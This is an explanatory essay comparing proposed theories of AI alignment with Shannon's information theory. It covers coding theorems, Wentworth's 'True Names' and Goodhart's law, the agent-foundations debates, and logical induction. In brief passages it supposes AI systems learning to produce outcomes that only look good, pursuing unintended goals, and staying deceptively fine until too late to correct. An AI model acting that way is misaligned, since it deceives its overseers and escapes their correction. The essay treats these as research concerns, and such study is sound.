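# Candidate Theories of AI Alignment Judged by the Standard of Information Theory

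## What information theory delivered

Information theory is the mathematical study of how compactly a sender can represent messages and how reliably a receiver can recover them after noise has damaged them. Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories founded it with a single article in 1948. Mobile phones, modems, disk drives and space probes use codes that grew out of it. Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, hope their field will get a similar founding theory. Judging whether any candidate comes close requires knowing what Shannon's theory contains, which parts of it engineers used, and how long it took to put those parts to use.

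### The problem Shannon chose

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, took the basic problem of communication to be reproducing at one point a message selected at another. In his model, a source selects a message from a set of possible messages, a transmitter turns it into a signal, a channel carries the signal and may corrupt it, and a receiver reconstructs the message for its destination. The engineer cannot know in advance which message the source will select, so the system has to work for the whole set. The relevant facts about the set are therefore how many messages it contains and how probable each one is.

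Shannon's theory leaves out what messages mean. He wrote that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem", and he meant this as a choice about scope. IBM Research's *What happens when information theory accounts for reasoning?* illustrates the limitation with two single bits, one from a faulty sensor and one that tells a self-driving vehicle to brake. The first may be worthless and the second may save a life, but Shannon's measure is the same for both. The article describes recent work by Luis Lastras and collaborators that accounts for some of what Shannon left out, with a new quantity for what a receiver can deduce from a message as well as what it receives. Still, leaving out meaning is a large part of why the original problem had a solution. A network can carry speech, photographs and medical records without anyone first deciding what they mean.

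### Entropy and the limit on compression

The central quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty of a random variable. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a certain outcome has 0, and a choice among n equally likely options has log₂ n. Shannon showed that, up to the choice of unit, only the entropy formula meets three reasonable requirements: it varies continuously with the probabilities, it grows with the number of equally likely options, and splitting one choice into two successive ones leaves the total unchanged. He wrote that the theory did not need this result and that the real justification of the definitions would "reside in their implications". Many quantities have attractive axioms, but entropy became important because of the theorems that follow from it.

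One of Shannon's examples shows the first of these. A source emits the letters A, B, C and D independently, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A fixed-length code needs two binary digits per letter. The entropy is 1.75 bits per letter, and the code A = 0, B = 10, C = 110, D = 111 achieves that average by giving shorter codewords to more common letters.

The source coding theorem generalises the example. For any source with entropy H bits per symbol, a sender who encodes long enough blocks can bring the average length as close as desired to H binary digits per symbol. No code that preserves the message can average less than H. The first statement is the achievability half of the theorem (some method approaches the limit) and the second is the converse (no method can pass it). Shannon stated both for a noiseless channel that carries C bits per second, over which a sender can transmit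 at a rate as close as desired to C/H symbols per second but cannot exceed C/H.

Nearly all the probability for a source's long messages of N symbols falls on about 2^(NH) messages, which are all roughly equally likely. NH binary digits are enough to give each of these messages its own number, but noticeably fewer digits are not.

People can also estimate the entropy of sources that nobody designed. Shannon put the redundancy of ordinary English at roughly 50%, ignoring any structure that spans more than about eight letters. He got similar figures from several independent methods, including deleting letters from a passage and asking a person to restore them.

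A sender usually has to guess the probabilities, and a related quantity measures the cost of guessing wrong. If the true distribution is p and the sender builds the code for a different distribution q, the KL divergence

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x))

is the number of extra bits per symbol that the mistake costs, apart from rounding codewords to whole digits. Someone who treats Shannon's four letters as equally likely spends 2 bits on each instead of 1.75, and D(p‖q) is indeed 0.25. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree, and it is infinite if q gives probability zero to something that can happen. Gray (2026), in *Errata & Comments Entropy and Information Theory*, traces it to Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, who published it in 1951 with statistical problems in mind. It is not symmetric: the cost of using q when p is true generally differs from the cost of using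 p when q is true.

### Noise and the capacity of a channel

Suppose a source sends 1,000 random binary digits per second and the channel gets one in a hundred wrong. Shannon showed that subtracting the errors, which gives 990 bits per second, overstates how much information arrives. He considered a channel so noisy that the received digits have nothing to do with the transmitted ones. Half of them would still match by chance, so the same subtraction would give 500 bits per second, even though the receiver could do just as well by flipping a coin.

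The missing ingredient is that the receiver does not know where the errors are. Write H(X|Y) for the uncertainty about the input X that remains, on average, once the receiver has seen the output Y. The mutual information is then

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y),

the number of bits that one variable tells about the other. In Shannon's example the remaining uncertainty is 0.081 bits per digit, so the channel delivers 919 bits per second. He called this quantity the rate of transmission; the present name, as Gray recounts, appears in the notes for a course that Robert Fano taught at MIT in 1952–53. Mutual information is also a special case of KL divergence, since it measures how badly the assumption that X and Y are independent stands in for their true joint distribution.

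How much gets through depends partly on how the sender uses the channel. Taking the best case over all possible input distributions removes that dependence and leaves a number that belongs to the channel alone, its capacity:

C = max I(X;Y), with the maximum over all distributions of X.

A channel that flips each bit independently with probability p has a capacity of 1 − H(p) bits per use, where H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. For p = 0.11, that entropy is almost exactly 0.5, so the capacity is about 0.5 bits per use.

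The natural defence against such a channel is repetition. The sender transmits every bit three times and the receiver takes a majority vote, which is wrong only if the channel flips at least two of the three copies. This lowers the error rate from 11% to 3 × 0.11² × 0.89 + 0.11³, or about 3.4%, but cuts the transmission rate to a third. Five copies lower the error rate to about 1.1% at a fifth of the transmission rate. For a slightly better channel, with 10% noise, MacKay calculates in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* that a disk drive would need about sixty copies of every bit to reach an acceptable error rate of one in 10¹⁵.

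Shannon's noisy-channel coding theorem showed that a sender can make errors rarer without driving the rate towards zero. The evidence above suggests otherwise, and most scientists before 1948 thought that no scheme could avoid this trade-off, according to *Error Correction and Shannon's Noisy Coding Theorem* (Moitra, 2022). The theorem proves that codes exist that make the probability of error as small as anyone likes at any rate below capacity, and that none exist for rates above it. For the bit-flipping channel, Moitra shows that above capacity the probability that even the best code recovers the message goes to zero as the blocks get longer. With 11% noise, a sender can therefore transmit at a rate of 0.49, about one and a half times the rate of threefold repetition, with errors as rare as the application requires.

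Both halves have a short intuitive argument. The converse follows from counting strings. In a block of 1,000 bits, the channel will flip about 110, and there are roughly 2^500 ways to choose which. So every codeword (a string that the sender has agreed to use) needs a set of about 2^500 received strings that the receiver will decode to it. Only 2^1000 strings exist, so at most about 2^500 of these sets fit without serious overlap, and 1,000 uses of the channel can carry at most about 500 bits of message.

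To prove achievability, Shannon chose the codewords at random. If there are somewhat fewer than 2^500 of them, a received string is unlikely to also fall into the cloud of a wrong codeword, and the chance shrinks as the blocks get longer. This holds on average over all random codebooks, so at least one codebook must do at least as well as the average. Discarding the worst half of its codewords shortens the message by one bit and keeps the chance of error small for every remaining message.

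### Two senses of "limit"

The word "limit" has two meanings here, and a result can easily involve one without the other. A limit can be what happens as something grows without bound, such as the length of a block, the amount of data, or the time a learner has had. It can also be a barrier that no method can get past.

Repetition gives only the first kind of limit, in which the error on each bit tends to zero as the number of copies grows. This theorem gives no reason to think repetition is a good method, because it leaves open whether another method does far better. The converse of the source coding theorem gives a barrier that holds for messages of any length. For the four-letter source, no code that a receiver can decode unambiguously averages less than 1.75 bits per letter.

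Shannon's capacity theorem is a limit in both senses. Capacity is the rate that the best codes approach as blocks lengthen, and it is also the rate that no code can reliably exceed. But a statement about ever longer blocks leaves a practical question unanswered, since real blocks have a length. Polyanskiy, Poor and Verdú (2010), in *Channel Coding Rate in the Finite Blocklength Regime*, found that the best rate at block length n and error probability ε is closely approximated by

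C − √(V/n) Q⁻¹(ε),

where V is a second number computed from the channel and Q⁻¹ comes from the tail of the bell curve. Their bounds are tight enough to make this useful for blocks as short as 100. For the channel with 11% noise, V is about 0.89. If one block in a thousand may fail, the formula gives a best rate of about 0.41 for blocks of 1,000 bits and about 0.47 for blocks of 10,000. The 0.5 is real, but a system with short blocks should not expect to get it.

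### From a proof to working codes

The theorem proved that excellent codes exist but did not give engineers a practical way to build one. Nearly all random codebooks are good, but few are usable. At a rate of 0.5 and a length of 1,000, the codebook has 2^500 entries, too many to write down or search for the closest match. Shannon acknowledged that following his proof was generally impractical and that, apart from trivial and limiting cases, nobody had found an explicit sequence of codes approaching the ideal. His article does include one code that exactly reaches capacity, on an artificial channel that damages at most one bit in each block of seven. The code, by his colleague Richard Hamming, adds three check bits to every four message bits.

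Closing the gap took about half a century. *Channel Coding* (Costello and Forney, 2006) traces this history mostly through one channel, a radio or telephone link with random background noise. For a link with bandwidth W and a given ratio of signal power to noise power (SNR), the capacity is W log₂(1 + SNR) bits per second. The formula also gives the least power with which any code could deliver a given rate, so engineers could score every code by how much more power it needed. The figures below are from Costello and Forney, with decibels converted into multiples of power. Each compares a scheme's power with the minimum for its rate, at about one wrong bit in 100,000 (one in a million for the last row).

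| Scheme | Gap to the Shannon limit | Power needed, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| No coding | 7.8 dB | 6.0 |
| NASA's standard code, 1970s | 2.5 dB | 1.8 |
| Turbo code, 1993 | 0.7 dB | 1.17 |
| Long irregular LDPC code, 2001 (simulated) | 0.04 dB | 1.01 |

Capacity was useful long before any code came close to it. It showed how much power better coding could save, which for a space probe with bandwidth to spare was at most about 11 decibels at that error rate, or a factor of thirteen. Capacity also guided design. In the 1970s Gottfried Ungerboeck wanted to add error correction to telephone modems without using more bandwidth, which meant enlarging the set of distinct signals a modem could send. He calculated from capacity that doubling the set would capture most of the possible gain, so he designed his codes to use a doubled set. The 1986 international standard for modems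 running at 9,600 bits per second included a code of this type. Peter Elias had shown in 1955 that linear codes, which are far easier to implement, perform as well on average as completely random ones, so designers could search only among linear codes without losing performance.

Capacity also let people tell whether a line of research had run out. At a workshop in Florida in 1971, Ned Weldon gave a talk that became famous as "coding is dead". This was wrong about coding in general, because the codes of the day were still decibels away from the limit. Costello and Forney think it was about right for the algebraic methods that then dominated the field, which aimed to keep codewords as far apart as possible. Those methods produced very useful codes, including the ones on compact discs, but reaching capacity required other methods. Costello and Forney asked again in 2006 whether coding was dead,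 when systems routinely came within 1 decibel of the limit, and concluded that little performance remained to be gained on the classical channels.

The breakthrough came from codes that look random but have enough structure to decode. In 1993 Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes. The sender encodes the message twice with simple encoders, scrambling the order of the bits before the second encoding. Two decoders then pass their estimates back and forth, improving them on each round. Many in the audience assumed the results contained a 3-decibel error, but other laboratories confirmed them within a year. Researchers then rediscovered low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, which Robert Gallager had invented in the early 1960s along with an iterative decoder similar to modern ones. The hardware of the time could not run them, and the field largely forgot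 them for thirty years.

Turbo and LDPC codes approached capacity in simulations and in products well before anyone could prove in general that they would reach it. As of 2006, Costello and Forney knew of such a proof for LDPC codes on only one type of channel, where symbols either arrive intact or are erased. Erdal Arıkan's polar codes, published in 2009, supplied the explicit construction and practical decoder that Shannon's proof had lacked. They provably achieve capacity on every symmetric channel with binary input, and *Challenges and some new directions in channel coding* (2015) lists them among the landmarks of the field. *Polar Codes* later proved that their block length needs to grow only polynomially as the gap to capacity shrinks.

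### Three questions to put to a theory

Shannon's theory did three separate things for communication, and each of them makes a test that any other theory can pass or fail.

The first test is whether the theory defines a precise quantity that someone can compute or estimate for a real system and that answers a practical question. Channel capacity passes this test because it is the fastest rate at which a given link can carry data reliably.

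The second test is whether the theory has a limit theorem, which establishes what the best possible method can achieve. The theorem needs both an achievability proof, which shows that some method can reach the limit, and a converse, which shows that no method can exceed it. Proving only that some method eventually succeeds, or only that some goal is out of reach, is not enough.

The third is whether the theory has an engineering consequence, meaning something that people design, measure or stop attempting because of it. Demanding a finished product would be unfair, since 45 years passed between Shannon's article and the first turbo code. But engineers were measuring their codes against capacity for most of that time, so it is reasonable to ask what the users of even a young theory now do differently.

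## Why alignment researchers look for a theory of this kind

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, including in situations that nobody foresaw during training. The common approach is to have people rate a system's behaviour and then train the system to earn high ratings. Some researchers think this will fail for very capable systems unless someone first works out, mathematically, what agents and goals are. They call this work agent foundations. John Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) makes the case for it, and its main example comes from information theory.

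### Wentworth's argument

Suppose people label outcomes as good or bad, and an AI learns to bring about the ones labeled good. Wentworth thinks this can go wrong in two ways. People sometimes label bad outcomes as good, so the AI learns to produce outcomes that only look good. The AI may also learn a goal that fits the labels in training but not elsewhere. He compares this to human evolution, which selected people for reproductive success and produced people who use condoms.

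Both problems can stay small while the AI does roughly what it did in training. They become serious under heavy optimization because of Goodhart's law, which holds that a proxy stops being a good proxy once it becomes the target. Wentworth illustrates the law with a story about a Soviet nail factory. When planners rewarded the number of nails, the factory made tiny, useless ones. The planners then switched to rewarding total weight, and the factory made nails that were more like lumps of steel.

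Wentworth thinks some measures are not proxies and will not eventually fail like this, and he draws on information theory to explain why. In his example, engineers are building a secure device that gives off a faint radio signal, and they arrange for the signal to have zero correlation with the data inside. An adversary recovers information about the data anyway, using more complicated statistics. For example, let the secret X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the signal be Y = X². The correlation is zero because the positive and negative values of X cancel. But an adversary who sees Y = 0 knows X exactly, and the mutual information (the number of bits of information Y gives about X, on average) is 0.918.

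If the engineers achieve zero mutual information instead, the adversary cannot learn anything about X from any calculation on Y. Mutual information is zero only when X and Y are independent, which means that each value of X is exactly as probable after someone sees Y as it was before.

Wentworth calls a definition of this quality a "True Name", meaning a mathematical formulation that keeps working as intended under a lot of optimization pressure. This property is close to what a converse provides. Shannon's converse applies to every possible code, including those nobody had thought of in 1948, and zero mutual information likewise rules out every attack on the signal. A guarantee about a very capable AI would also need to cover every strategy the AI might find, since its designers cannot list them.

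For the labelling problem, Wentworth suggests looking for such a definition of human values, of something that points to them, or of a substitute such as corrigibility (roughly, a system's willingness to let people correct it). For the other problem, a True Name for goals and optimizers would let researchers inspect a trained system for goals they did not intend. Defining these concepts soon requires defining others. For example, someone might define what it means for Alice to want an apple by giving her a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. The inputs to that function are variables in her world model, so the definition also needs an account of how a variable in her head corresponds to an actual apple. This problem leads Wentworth to abstraction, the subject of his own research.

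He also proposes an "acid test" for a True Name, which is to show by proof and experiment that systems meeting the definition have the other properties people expect of the concept. Shannon had similarly judged his definition of entropy by its implications.

### How far the radio example goes

One reader of Wentworth's post objected that nobody can confirm zero mutual information. If two people each flip a fair coin three times and both get heads, heads, tails, their flips appear to share 0.918 bits, even though the coins are independent. Real components also influence one another slightly, so the true value is almost never exactly zero.

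Wentworth replied that Goodhart's law is about generalization, not approximation. Suppose a proxy v is within ε of the true value u for every possible outcome. Let a be the outcome that maximizes v and b the one that maximizes u. Then

u(a) ≥ v(a) − ε ≥ v(b) − ε ≥ u(b) − 2ε,

so even perfect optimization of the proxy loses at most 2ε. The nail factory went wrong because the number of nails tracked their usefulness only for the kinds of nails that factories were already making. Mutual information also tolerates small errors. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, a leak of 0.0001 bits can raise an adversary's chance of guessing the secret by at most about 0.6 percentage points, whatever method the adversary uses.

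This answers the complaint about exactness but not the problem of measurement. Wentworth's inequality needs a bound that holds everywhere, while samples cover only the conditions they were taken in. Another reply was that engineers can establish the bound from the design. Programmers do something similar when they write loops they know will end, even though no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. The objector answered that people have complete specifications of programs but not of physical systems. Alignment looks more like the case of physical systems, because training produces neural networks that nobody designed piece by piece.

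Another commenter pointed out that secrets can leak through combinations of signals. Suppose the key is a random bit K, the device's electricity use reveals an unrelated random bit E, and the radio emits 1 when K and E differ and 0 when they match. Neither the radio signal nor the electricity use alone has any mutual information with the key, but anyone who sees both can work out the key. The definition still works if the engineers apply it to everything the adversary observes taken together, but they have to know what that includes. So a True Name protects against clever uses of the channels in the engineers' model, but not against a channel they left out.

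### Whether the right definitions exist

Other readers doubted that the concepts alignment needs have True Names at all. One gave three kinds of failure:

- The clean theory may be too far from the problem. The Standard Model of physics covers all the important physics behind protein folding, but predicting how proteins fold still took AlphaFold, a neural network.
- The clean definition may capture something nobody needs. The theory of "tiling agents" gives an exact account of agents that build successors and prove things about them, but people do not much care whether an AI can rigorously prove things about its successor.
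- The question may be a bad one, like asking for the True Name of a crab.

One reply to this list was that most concepts look messy until someone finds the right theory. Newton's early notes on optics were largely lists of facts, and only hindsight shows which ones mattered. This is a fair reason to keep looking, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular search will succeed.

Human values are an especially hard case. One commenter argued that a person's preferences come from a lifetime of experience and contradict each other. Even a complete description of them would leave open what an AI should do about the contradictions, which is a moral question. Wentworth proposed looking for a simple way to point to a complicated thing. The value of a nail is complicated, but competitive markets and reputations reliably lead to good nails, and economists have an exact theory of such markets. His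 critic replied that this works only while factory owners are not too clever. Wentworth agreed, and said the theory is useful because it identifies the conditions under which markets fail. That is a real advantage, but one of those conditions is a participant smart enough to get around the mechanism, which is the situation alignment researchers fear.

Wentworth accepts that people can succeed without a theory. They made good nails before anyone had a mathematical account of markets, and one-time pads (ciphers that use each random key only once) seemed obviously secure before anyone could prove it. But he worries that people also repeatedly got markets and encryption badly wrong, and that a misaligned AI might look fine until it was too late to correct. Another commenter thought this argument presented too stark a choice. No one knows how strongly training pushes a capable system away from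 human control. If the push is weak, ordinary training may be enough, and if it is moderate, better oversight may handle it. Alignment would depend on finding True Names only if the push were extreme.

### The dispute over exact laws

The protein-folding objection is one version of an older disagreement about whether agency has exact laws. In 2018 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, called the belief that it does "realism about rationality". *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate, quotes him describing it as a mindset in which intelligence is "more like momentum than like fitness". Physicists can define momentum with an equation and prove things about it. Evolutionary fitness is just as central to biology, but nobody can calculate an organism's fitness from a few basic traits, because it depends on nearly everything about the organism and its environment.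 Ngo expected intelligence to resemble fitness, partly because it is messy in brains and neural networks.

One respondent rejected the example because fitness has a good definition in terms of expected descendants, and biologists use mathematical models of evolution. A general theory can be simple even when each organism is complicated. Another respondent noted that algorithms tend to get more complicated as they get better. The schoolbook method of multiplying two n × n matrices is simple and takes about n³ steps. Methods that take about n^2.8 steps are more complicated, and those that take about n^2.4 are more complicated still. If intelligence works like this, a simple theory might describe only poor versions of it.

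Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, asked not whether a theory exists but whether it would help. His argument, as the wiki page reconstructs it, is that engineers can build many layers of design on an exact theory but very few on an imprecise one. Real AI systems sit at least two layers above any theory of rational agents, and those theories will always be relatively imprecise. Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, thought that knowing how to build an agent from the ground up would also help people predict, at least roughly, what other AI systems will do. The wiki page adds that even an exact theory may be hard to apply to a system that nobody built with it. This concern matters more now than it did in 2018, because developers train their leading models without using any theory of agency. Channel capacity, by contrast, limits every code, including those designed without information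 theory.

Ngo now accepts something close to the view he once criticized. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he says he thinks the principles of agency are "scale-free", so that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can help with technical alignment.

### Can the work proceed without experiments?

Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes a field that is not quite mathematics or science, because it studies real-world agents almost entirely by mathematical means. Altair's model for the field is computer science, where computation is the same whatever the machine is made of. Once people had the right definition of computation, they could prove important results without checking each one against hardware. They worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had built a quantum computer. Altair sees little use for experiments on agents because, as of August 2025,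 sufficiently powerful agents did not exist, would be dangerous to create, and differed from the available models.

An anonymous critic replied that this comparison relies on selection effects, because people remember the pure mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the far larger amount that did not. The critic added that computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory. The critic also pointed out that humans and current AI models are both agents to some degree, and saw little reason to trust a theory of agency about the first dangerous AI if it does not apply to either of them. The commenter aysja answered that thought alone has produced many of science's basic concepts, including information theory, and that most experiments lead nowhere too.

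Two commenters questioned Altair's claim that Alan Turing was trying to build better computers. As they understood the history, Turing devised his theory to settle a problem in pure logic, and the practical work came later. Altair admitted to being somewhat unsure. If the commenters are right, the example is even better evidence that purely theoretical work can become useful, but weaker evidence that people can aim such work at an engineering goal.

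Nate Showell compared agent foundations to string theory, which concerns energies that physicists cannot reach. Altair replied that the aim is a theory with testable predictions about current and near-future systems, but that after a little over three years there was no theory yet to test. Cole Wyeth gave an example from related work on Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every computable explanation and favours the simple ones. Wyeth had predicted that language models would approximate it reasonably well from examples in their prompts, without further training. The results seemed to agree, though Wyeth called this evidence very loose.

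In *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, a series of posts from June 2026, Fernand0 argues that giving agent foundations "more empirical grounding" is an obvious compromise but makes no sense. A self-contained body of concepts and proofs about agency would need no experiments, and if no such body exists, the experiments belong to some other field. Building a computer, for example, applies computability theory without improving it. In a follow-up, *Bunk in AF*, Fernand0 adds that supporters and critics can agree that the field contains worthless work, but supporters regard failed attempts as normal in a young field, while critics think they show that there is no field.

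No experiment can make a proof more valid, but experiments can show whether its assumptions hold for a real system. Information theory has always needed that kind of check. The capacity formula for a noisy telephone line applies only if the noise is roughly of the assumed kind, and someone has to measure the line to confirm that. Shannon's 1948 article also included estimates for an existing system, written English.

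*Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, a 2026 post, complains that some of the field's mathematics only makes metaphors look precise. In the replies, someone who had given a talk on the field asked why researchers had not examined ChatGPT for logical induction, or Gemini for infra-Bayesian reasoning. Logical induction and infra-Bayesianism are theories of how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs, and the speaker argued that mathematics meant for any agent ought to apply to these systems. Another reply defended the lack of experiments by saying that nobody can study a superintelligence before it exists, which is true but does not explain why researchers should not test a general theory on existing agents.

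*Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, also from June 2026, observes that critics have never shown the task to be impossible; researchers fail at it and give up. The post suggests asking how abstract a theory of agency should be. Computation has theories at several levels, from what any machine could compute in principle, through what is feasible in a universe like ours, to what a particular chip does. A theory of agency might be exact at the most abstract level even if most of what alignment needs depends on the lower levels.

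### The steam-engine model

Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, gives a different account of how theory comes to serve safety. Engineers improved steam engines by trial and error for decades before anyone understood heat. In 1817 a boiler explosion on a steam packet at Norwich killed ten people, and Parliament set up a committee, which recommended safety valves, pressure tests before use, and wrought iron instead of cast iron. Engineers also knew by then that higher pressures and temperatures gave better engines. Thermodynamics later explained why, and the kinetic theory of gases then explained thermodynamics in terms of moving particles.

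Hoogland thinks AI is now at the stage the committee was at. Developers know that more data, computation and parameters improve performance in regular ways, but they cannot reliably predict which abilities will appear. Their guardrails are like safety valves, and their tests for dangerous capabilities are like pressure tests. On this view, the theory should start from regularities measured in trained networks and explain them well enough to predict what happens in new conditions. *Alignment needs empirical evidence* (2022) similarly proposes producing deception and other feared behaviours in current models, under safe conditions, so that researchers have something to build a theory from.

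Thermodynamics is a good precedent by Shannon's standard. Sadi Carnot argued in 1824 that the maximum efficiency of a heat engine depends only on the two temperatures between which it works. In the 1850s William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) and Rudolf Clausius gave the result its modern form. No engine working between a hot temperature T₁ and a cold one T₂, both measured from absolute zero, can turn more than a fraction 1 − T₂/T₁ of the heat it takes in into work (the converse), and an ideal engine reaches this limit (achievability). With a boiler at 150°C and surroundings at 20°C, the limit is about 31%. Engineers could see from the formula why hotter boilers were worth having.

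It is less convincing as a precedent for safety. Carnot's limit concerns efficiency and cannot be used to predict when a boiler will burst, which depends on the strength of the metal. The committee's valves and pressure tests did not require thermodynamics. Boiler explosions were also obvious, so engineers could learn from each one, whereas Wentworth's argument is about failures that look like success.

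The history of communication does not fully fit either model. Engineers had run telegraphs for about a century before Shannon's article, so he had many working systems to think about. But engineers had drawn the wrong conclusion from practice about what they had to give up for reliability, and it took a proof to correct them.

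## Logical induction and probabilities for unproved statements

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or disprove them. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced it in 2016. They defined it with an imaginary stock market, in which the probability of a statement is the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true.

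### Why ordinary probability fails here

Someone can be unsure what a computer will output for two reasons. They may not know its input, perhaps because it depends on a coin toss they did not see. Or they may know exactly what the program does but not have had time to work out the answer. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) illustrate the second reason with a program that works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, a question that can be settled by calculation without observing anything.

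Probability theory deals well with uncertainty about empirical facts but does not allow uncertainty about mathematical ones. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, because in logic a true statement follows from anything. By the rules of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. So if φ is true, a reasoner who obeys the rules must be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never computed a digit of π.

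The classic argument for those rules has the same flaw. A reasoner whose probabilities break the rules will accept a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. But if someone gives φ a probability of 10%, a bookmaker who has computed the digit is certain to win money from them. Only a reasoner who already knows every logical fact is safe. Philosophers had been asking for a weaker requirement since the 1960s, and Garrabrant and colleagues chose to limit how long the bookmaker can think.

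### The market and its traders

The setup has three parts. The first is a deductive process, which produces a growing list of established statements. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters.

The second part is the reasoner, which acts as the market. Each day it posts a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence and must buy or sell shares at that price. Pₙ(φ) is the price of sentence φ on day n.

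The third part is the traders, which are programs that each produce a daily strategy specifying how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell given the prices so far. A trader must produce its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Shares in an undecided sentence may never pay out, so a trader's holdings are valued separately in each possible "world". A world is a way of labelling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything on the list so far. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all of each day's worlds, has a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. A reasoner whose prices meet it is a logical inductor.

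Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day risks only what it spends before the proof appears, and from then on gains 50 cents a day without limit. Traders can also profit from sentences that are never proved or disproved. Suppose "φ or ψ" is provable, although neither φ nor ψ is, and the market prices φ at 20 cents and ψ at 30. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total. Once the list includes "φ or ψ", those shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world.

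Strategies must also be continuous, so a tiny change in price can produce only a tiny change in how much a trader buys or sells. This requirement deals with a paradox. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and its shares are worth $1, and if not, they are worth nothing. A trader who buys below 50 cents and sells at or above it would leave the market with no stable price. A continuous trader who buys at one price and sells at another must have some price in between at which it does neither.

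### How the algorithm finds prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process, by constructing one. The construction starts with the problem of setting prices against a single trader. Take any list of prices V for the sentences the trader deals in, add to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, and cut off the result at 0 and 1:

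new price of φ = max(0, min(1, V(φ) + shares of φ bought at V)).

This rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost $0, so it cannot profit in any world. The algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds one close enough to those prices that the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n.

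Next, the algorithm combines all the traders into one. It lists every program with every polynomial time limit and cuts off any program that exceeds its limit. For each trader and each whole number b, it makes a copy of the trader and shrinks the copy's trades as needed so that the copy can never lose more than b dollars. It then merges these copies into a single "trading firm". The copy of trader k with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b), and trader k joins on day k.

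If any trader could exploit the market, so could the firm, because a fixed fraction of an unlimited profit is still unlimited and the other copies can lose at most $2 in total. But the market sets its prices to keep the firm's profit over all days below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1. So no trader can exploit the market.

### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues list twelve properties that people have wanted in a reasoner of this kind, all of which their algorithm has. They designed it for only two, computability and resistance to efficient bookmakers, and proved that the other ten follow. This is good evidence for the definition by the standard of Wentworth's "acid test". Most of the proofs describe a trader who would get rich if the property failed.

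The price of every sentence converges, because if a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices are also coherent, meaning they obey the ordinary rules of probability. The limit is 1 for theorems and 0 for contradictions, and if φ provably implies ψ, then ψ is at least as probable as φ. Sentences that the axioms leave undecided have limits strictly between 0 and 1.

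Coherence in the limit is not hard to achieve by itself, and an earlier algorithm by Abram Demski already did so. The more interesting theorems are about the prices a logical inductor assigns to sentences before they are proved. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. The sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down for each n, but the only way to prove it may be to run the program, which could take until long after day n. For large n, a logical inductor nevertheless prices the nth sentence near $1 by day n. The same holds for any sequence of theorems that a program can write down in polynomial time, however long their proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

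An inductor also learns how statements constrain each other. If exactly one of three statements about each input is true, the prices the inductor assigns to them eventually add up to about $1, even when it cannot determine which one is true.

Calibration is harder to guarantee. Ideally, about 80% of the statements that a reasoner prices near 80 cents should be true. But sentences might come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more, with every sentence in a cluster making the same claim about whether some remote digit of π is even. The right price for each is 50 cents, yet a reasoner who posts that price will look badly wrong whenever a cluster of a billion sentences turns out to be true. The theorem therefore guarantees only that if the share of true sentences among those priced near 80 cents converges, it converges to about 80%, and that otherwise it still comes back near 80% infinitely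 often.

The self-trust theorem relates an inductor's current probabilities to its future ones. Roughly, conditional on later giving φ a probability above 95%, the inductor already gives φ at least about 95%. Formal logic has no direct equivalent, because a consistent system of the usual kind cannot prove that everything it proves is true. An inductor avoids this problem by using probabilities and continuous conditions. The theorem interests alignment researchers because an AI that plans ahead or modifies itself has to rely on reasoning it has not yet done.

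### The late digits of π

Let the nth sentence be "the A(n)th decimal digit of π is a 7", where A(n) is the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. Each sentence is short, and in principle someone could check it by computing the digit, but there is no time to do so by day n. A sensible reasoner with no better information would say 10%, and a logical inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n approaches 10 cents.

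This result assumes that the digits look random to anyone with limited time. More exactly, it assumes that if any efficient rule picks out some of these sentences, then in the long run one in ten of its picks will be true. This must hold even for rules that use the market's prices, because the traders in the proof use them.

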